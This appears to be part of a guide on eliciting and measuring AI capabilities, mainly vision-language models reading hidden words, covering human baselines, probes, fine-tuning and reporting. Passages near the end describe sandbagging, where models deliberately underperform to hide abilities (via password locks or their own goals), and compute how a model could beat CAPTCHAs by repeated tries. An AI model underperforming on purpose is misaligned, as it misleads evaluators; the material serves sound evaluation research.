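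Patients in memory tests and AI models can both guess from a category cue. A patient who hears "fruit" may say "grapes" without remembering the word. Clinicians get some idea of how much a patient is guessing by counting the wrong words the patient produces, known as intrusions. An evaluator can measure a model's guessing better by asking it the cued question in a separate run without the picture.

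Clinicians usually give a cue after a patient has failed, so a cued answer is also a second attempt. With a model, an evaluator can separate the effects of the two by giving the cue from the start in one run and a second attempt without the cue in another. Doing the same with people would require different groups, because people can't deliberately forget a cue.

Clinicians compare patients with people of similar age and education, who presumably learned the names of common animals in much the same way. Models have no such natural comparison group. A cue that helps people by reminding them of something familiar might help a model by changing which part of the prompt it answers, so people and models can gain equally from a cue for different reasons.

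### A checklist for matching

The choice of participants can change a human score as much as the help they get. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. For six of its ten tasks, people first did a short training phase, and only those who scored at or above the median went on. The human answer to each question was the majority vote of five people, and the score was based on 100 questions, which for one task was 3% of the test set.

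Voting can raise a score considerably. If five people each have an 80% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. A model that answers once should be compared with the 80%. To use the 94%, the evaluator should also let the model answer five times and take the majority answer.

Before treating the difference between two scores as a difference in ability, an evaluator should check these conditions:

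| Condition | What to match or report | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The explanation, practice, solved examples and feedback | People get a tutorial and a practice puzzle, while the model gets one sentence |
| Cue | The exact wording, and when each side receives it | People hear that the picture hides a word. GestaltBench's smaller test avoided this by giving people and models the same questions |
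| Attempts | The number of answers, whether they may repeat, and whether one success is enough | The average person's first answer stands beside a model's best of five |
| Time | Viewing time and answering time for people, and the limit on reasoning for models | People see a picture for one second, while the model can refer back to it throughout its answer |
| View | The picture's size after any resizing, and the freedom to zoom, crop or step back | People can move back from the screen, but the model gets one fixed image |
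| Expertise | How the evaluator chose the people, and what they already knew | Expert solvers of rebus puzzles score at least twice as high as non-experts |
| Item selection | The same items for both, and the rule for keeping or removing them | HumanSightBench kept questions that people answered correctly and removed those that models found easy |

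## How much help must fail before one can say a model lacks the capability?

Suppose a model still fails to read the valley photograph after a hint, some solved examples, a set of smaller copies and 32 attempts, although people with the same help read it easily. No number of failures can prove that the model can't read hidden words, and a single clean success later would refute that conclusion. A success is clean if the answer was hard to guess, the prompt didn't give it away, and the reply would have been different for a different hidden word.

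*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between a capability being completely absent, partially present and robustly present. A clean success rules out complete absence but is only weak evidence of robust presence, so van Duijn and colleagues warn against inferring a capability from one passed test or its absence from one failed test.

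### Why failures can't prove absence

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove a limit on what testing can show when the evaluator can question a model but not look inside it. Here is a small version of their argument. There are 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million. A program either outputs 0 for all of them, or outputs 1 for a block of 1,001 neighbouring inputs at a random position. With T questions, the chance of hitting the block is at most about

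T × 1,001 / 2²⁰

which is 25% for 261 questions. The rest of the time the evaluator sees only zeros and can't tell the two programs apart.

In the paper, a 1 stands for an error, so the result is about certifying that a model never fails. The same arithmetic applies to certifying that a model never succeeds if a 1 stands for a success instead.

Random sampling removes much of the problem when the question is about a model's average performance. Wu and colleagues point out that randomly chosen test items give a sound estimate of that average on similar items, however the model works internally. An evaluator can therefore put a firm upper limit on how often a model reads hidden words with a given prompt and picture size.

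An evaluator testing for an ability wants to know how a model does with the best prompt and picture size, and averaging over many useless ones reveals little about that. On HC-Bench, for example, only shrinking the pictures helped, so an evaluator who stopped before trying it would have seen many failures and wrongly concluded that the models lacked the ability.

### What counts as having a capability

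People also disagree about what it means for a model to have a capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do a task if, under some test conditions (including the prompt and sampling settings), it would reliably succeed whenever it tried.

Each part of the definition has a job:

- "Reliably" excludes luck. A program that picks words at random will produce any given correct answer sooner or later, but it can't do much of anything.
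- "Some test conditions" keeps a poor prompt from counting against the model.
- "Whenever it tried" excludes coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's 57 is correct, but it isn't addition.

Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt if the best explanation for it is that the model was doing the task. They don't mean that the model has intentions. They suggest testing whether the output changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. For example, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer to a sum, but replacing "+" with "plus" shouldn't.

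Their procedure discards outputs that aren't attempts at the task before it counts successes. This suits the valley photograph, where "a mountain village" is an attempt to describe the scenery and so shouldn't count as a failure to read the word.

For perception, though, the suggested test can miss failures. If a model's encoder loses the letters, the model will give the same reply whether the hills spell HOPE or LOVE. The test would then classify the reply as no attempt and discard it, so a model that can't see the letters would never record a failure. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test won't suit every case, and advise caution when a model seems to try on only a few items. An evaluator could ask where each letter is, since a model that lists four letters and their positions, all wrong, has evidently tried.

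Training might also stop a model from ever attempting a task. It could still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can do the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment that would also require the model to have an available action, meaning one it is reasonably likely to take, that would lead to success.

### A model that is right once in 32 attempts

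Suppose a model reads each of 100 hidden words once in 32 attempts, and the words are hard to guess. Whether it has the ability depends on the definition:

| What counts as having the capability | Does this model have it? |
|---|---|
| Any success that isn't luck | Yes |
| A success rate clearly above zero | Yes if the required rate is 1%, no if it is 10% |
| Reliable success when it tries, under some conditions | Perhaps, depending on the other 31 replies |
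| What an ordinary user would get | No, since someone who asks once gets a wrong answer 97% of the time |

Under the second definition, from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a task is feasible for a model only if the model's chance of success exceeds zero by a set margin. The margin is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but researchers have to choose its size. Applying the definition also takes a lot of data, since one success in 32 attempts at a single picture is compatible with any success rate between about 0.1% and 16%.

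Under the third definition, the evaluator has to read the failed replies. If the other 31 replies to each picture describe the scenery, the model may read the word whenever it looks for one, and a clearer prompt should raise its score a great deal. If they are wrong words, the model is trying to read the word and failing, so it lacks the ability under these conditions, although a smaller picture might still help.

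The fourth definition resembles what Harding and Sharadin call a deployment-specific ability. Their example is a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful output. The product can't produce such outputs, even though the model inside it still can.

Researchers can avoid some of this dispute by reporting both the share of items a model solves at least once and the share it solves every time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) calls these the ceiling and the floor. A model that solves each item in only one of 32 attempts has a ceiling of 100% and a floor of zero, and readers can apply either standard.

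### Sounds that the encoder keeps and the model misses

All of these definitions look at what a model outputs. Researchers can also look for the missing information inside it.

*SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 audio models and model settings on 12 basic properties of sound, such as pitch, loudness and direction. Half of the 2,400 questions ask about one clip, for example whether its pitch is high or low. The other half ask the model to compare two clips. Every question has two options, so guessing scores 50%. Three people averaged 91% on a sample of 240 questions. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 72%, and about half the models scored close to 50%.

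Some scores had little to do with hearing. A model called BAT scored 3%, far below chance, because it seldom gave a valid A or B. Reasoning before answering didn't help much. One model, asked whether a clip was longer than 2.4 seconds, wrongly answered yes. With reasoning switched on, it wrote that it had timed the sound at about 2.5 seconds and gave the same wrong answer.

Sun and colleagues then took the audio encoders out of eight models and, without changing them, trained a small classifier, called a probe, to answer the questions from each encoder's output. The probes averaged at least 60% for all eight encoders, while most of the full models stayed near 50%. For some properties the probes came close to 90%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly lose the information after the encoder.

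The average is good evidence that the encoders keep some of the information. Each probe had only about 50 test questions, so 60% from a single probe could easily be luck, but the same average over 24 probes is unlikely to be. However, 60% on a two-way choice is only 20% after the usual correction for guessing. The encoders may have lost much of the information, or the probes may have been too simple to find it. The probes also learned from labelled examples, which the full models didn't get in the test.

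The two newest Qwen models were exceptions, since the full models did as well as their probes or better. A failed probe, like a wrong answer from the model, doesn't prove that information is missing. Probes often scored below 60% at recognising texture, yet Kimi-Audio, one of the eight models, answered 99% of those questions correctly.

### Facts that a model never states

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap in what language models know. They asked three small models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a vehicle, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They measured knowledge by how well the answers were ranked. Each question's score, K, is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer ranks higher, so K is 1 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

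They ranked the answers in several ways. Some used only the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs. Another used a probe on the model's internal state, trained on other questions. For the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, the answers from Gemma 2 included "Volvo" and "BMW", which makes an engine with the same number:

| Ranking method | Pairs in the right order | K |
|---|---|---|
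| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Probability of saying "true" when asked to check it | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe on the internal state | 8 of 8 | 1 |

On average across the three models, the probe's rankings scored 40% higher than the best ranking from output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list, and the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions (7.2% under a stricter count). So a model can fail 1,000 times and still contain information that identifies the right answer.

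Luck could explain some of these cases. A random ranking would put the right answer first one time in seven if the model gave only six different wrong answers, and about one time in 100 if it gave 100. The models were also small, and remembering a fact is different from perceiving a picture.

Conversely, the models often produced correct answers that even their internal states didn't mark as correct. At least one sampled answer was right for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe chose a right answer for only 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct answers the probe missed were guesses.

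### Is unused information a capability?

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes a view on which a model can add if it contains any circuit that adds, even if that circuit is never active. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together perform a computation. This view is useful for prediction because a small change to the prompt or the model could activate such a circuit.

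But stored information, unlike a circuit that adds, need not do anything. A simple program can measure a sound's loudness from a recording, though nobody would say the recording can hear. Likewise, reading loudness from an encoder's output shows only that the encoder has preserved that information.

The hidden facts are harder to dismiss. A question about a book's author doesn't contain the author's name, and the probe learned from other questions, so the information that identifies the right answer probably comes from the model. But the model never uses that information to answer, so it doesn't help someone who relies on the model for facts.

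It seems best to call this available information and reserve "capability" for something that shows up in the model's output under at least some conditions. The output need not be a written answer. Van Duijn and colleagues mention a model that can't reply in the format of a test about other people's beliefs, but still assigns the right completion a higher probability. That probability is part of the model's output, even though an ordinary test wouldn't record it.

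If a probe can read the hidden word from a VLM's encoder, it is too simple to report that the model doesn't see the letters. The evaluator also has a reason to keep looking for a prompt or a little training that would get the model to name the word.

### Which failures are worth fixing

When failures remain after the obvious help, it is useful to ask what it would take to fix each one:

| Kind of failure | Example with hidden words | What the evaluator does |
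|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The reply stops before it reaches the word, or the model refuses because it takes the picture for a security check | Fixes it wherever it appears, even in the final test |
| Trade-off | Shrinking the picture reveals large letters but makes small print unreadable | Fixes it case by case, or chooses one setting in advance and keeps it |
| Apparent limit | The model looks for letters and gets them wrong at every size | Tries to fix it before the final test, then counts what remains as failure |

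A spurious failure has little to do with the ability being tested, and its fix works on nearly any task. An apparent limit is a failure with no obvious fix, though one may still exist. Refusals are easy to misclassify because their wording can suggest that the model lacks the ability. A reply of "I can't view images" from a model that has been given an image is a spurious failure, and adding a sentence to the prompt may fix it.

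The evaluator should choose the best prompt using development pictures and keep a different set for the final score. Otherwise the best result will be partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 10%. On 100 pictures, chance typically moves each score by about 3 points, so the best of the 20 will score around 16%. On new pictures, that prompt will probably score about 10%.

In practice, an evaluator can stop after dealing with every major type of failure on the development pictures. If new types keep appearing, fixing the five most important is a reasonable minimum. A much lower score on the final pictures than on the development pictures suggests that the fixes worked only for the development pictures. Frequent failure on very easy pictures suggests that something in the test is still broken.

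The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asks evaluators to record each change they make, why they made it and how it affected the results. The network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, warns that too little effort at elicitation can miss a model's abilities and that too much tuning to one test can exaggerate them.

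An evaluator can also test the whole procedure on a model with a known hidden ability. Researchers make such models by training them to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure misses the known ability, its failure to find an ability in another model is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that further training brought out hidden abilities, but cautions that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that comes from a model's own goals or reasoning.

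### When training reveals an ability and when it teaches one

Further training, or fine-tuning, is the strongest way to look for an ability and the hardest to interpret. Harding and Sharadin treat the trained model as a new model, but they argue that success after a tiny amount of training is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

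A rising score doesn't show whether training drew out a capability the model already had or created a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy can improve with more training data in both cases. The training method doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original behaviour may only make existing answers more likely.

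When a model succeeds only after further training, the content of the training examples can help show whether it already had the ability. To test whether a vision-language model can read words hidden in pictures, such as letters formed by hills, an evaluator could train it on ordinary photographs of shop signs, with one-word answers. These examples teach it to report a word instead of describing the scene, but they contain no hidden words. If the model then reads hidden words, it probably had the ability already. If it succeeds only after training on thousands of pictures with hidden words, as in the Turing Eye Test's training experiment, the training may have taught it to find them.

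Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the same idea of training and testing on different kinds of task, so that the training doesn't simply teach the model the test tasks. But a model might stop underperforming on the training tasks and keep underperforming on the test tasks, so a failure after training on shop signs is much weaker evidence than a success.

A useful control for the cases in between would be to give the same training to a similar model whose encoder has random settings. If that model learns to read hidden words just as quickly, the training examples are enough to teach the task, and the original model's success shows little about what it could do before training.

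### Purpose decides when to stop

Failure can't prove that a model lacks a capability, no matter how much help the model was given, so the best way to decide when to stop testing is to consider what decision depends on the result.

A company that wants to use a VLM to describe photographs for blind customers needs to know how the model performs on those customers' own photographs with the product's prompt. An ability that appears only after three days of work on the prompt is irrelevant unless the company will use the improved prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends testing this kind of question under conditions as close as practical to actual use. Some elicitation is still useful, because a badly formatted prompt can make a product look worse than it would be.

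Ruling out a danger takes far more effort. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that it tests models at the upper limit of their abilities because skilled or malicious users may find what a simple test misses. It cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power for training would. The institute also considers how much skill, knowledge and computing power different attackers have.

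Redwood Research approaches this by comparing the testers with the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time testers probably have more labour and skill than all the terrorists who work alone, so those terrorists probably won't get a model to do anything the testers couldn't. But a hundred testers can't stand in for everyone who experiments with a freely downloadable model. Testers also have to repeat the work from time to time because methods improve.

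The purpose can matter a lot when judging the model that is right once in 32 attempts. Suppose the pictures are the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A person who uses the model on one such test will usually fail. But a program that can try 32 different tests will pass at least one 64% of the time, and with 100 tries it will do so 96% of the time. The program can also see from the website's response whether it got through, so it needs no other way to recognise a right answer.

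To rule out that danger, an evaluator can work backwards. If an attacker can make 1,000 tries and the acceptable chance of a break-in is 10%, the success rate p has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≤ 0.1

so p can be at most about 0.01%. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 28,000 misses in a row, with no successes. The result would apply only to the prompts, picture sizes and tools that the evaluator used, so most of the effort should go into finding good ones before the count begins.

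The difference between revealing an ability and teaching it also matters less here. If attackers can train the model themselves, the website faces much the same risk whether or not the model had the ability beforehand. The evaluator needs to know how much data and money the training would take.

Comparing two models is a third purpose, and the advice on it differs. A prompt that suits one model may work badly for another, so Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the best conditions for each model, as long as the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants the same scoring rules for every model, but says that whether the prompts should match depends on the purpose. If a team works for a week on the prompt for its own model and an hour on the prompt for a competitor's, the comparison will partly measure that difference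 in effort, so the report should state how much time each model received.

### What to put in the report

Reporting each kind of help separately lets readers with different purposes use the same results. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does something similar for tasks with several steps. It reports a model's score without help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with false ones. The score with false answers shows how easily wrong information in the prompt misleads the model.

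Here is what such a report might look like for an invented model and 200 pictures, each with a different hidden word:

| Test | Model | Chance level | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided: plain question, one answer | 1% | 0% | 85% |
| Cued: told that the picture hides a word, one answer | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| Several attempts: plain question, any of five answers right | 3% | 1% | 92% |
| Changed input: plain question with smaller copies added, one answer | 62% | 0% | 88% |
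| Cue, five attempts and smaller copies together | 90% | 4% | 98% |

The chance level comes from running the model with the same question and number of attempts but no picture. The choice of control can matter. Wei and colleagues write that, to check whether models needed the sound, some earlier audio tests replaced it with noise and one replaced it with a written caption. The caption lowered models' scores by only 5.9% on one benchmark but by 31.5% on another, so the first benchmark's questions were mostly about things that a caption can convey.

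Each human score should come from a separate group of people who got the same help as the model. If the evaluator didn't test people under some condition, they should mark that cell of the table as untested. Filling it with the unaided human score would hide the fact that the model got help and the people didn't.

The report also needs the exact prompts, the picture sizes after any resizing, the sampling temperature, the scoring rule and the model's version. If the model had several attempts, the report should include how often all five answers were right. It should also list the measures that didn't help, so that the next evaluator doesn't spend time on them again.

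In this example, the hint and the extra attempts made little difference, but the smaller copies raised the score from 1% to 62%. Only the separate tests can show which measure was responsible; the combined test can't. The evaluator could fairly say that the model reads most of the hidden words when someone supplies smaller copies and almost none otherwise. If the model had scored zero in every test, the evaluator could report that it read none of 200 hidden words with these kinds of help, and give the highest success rate consistent with that many failures.
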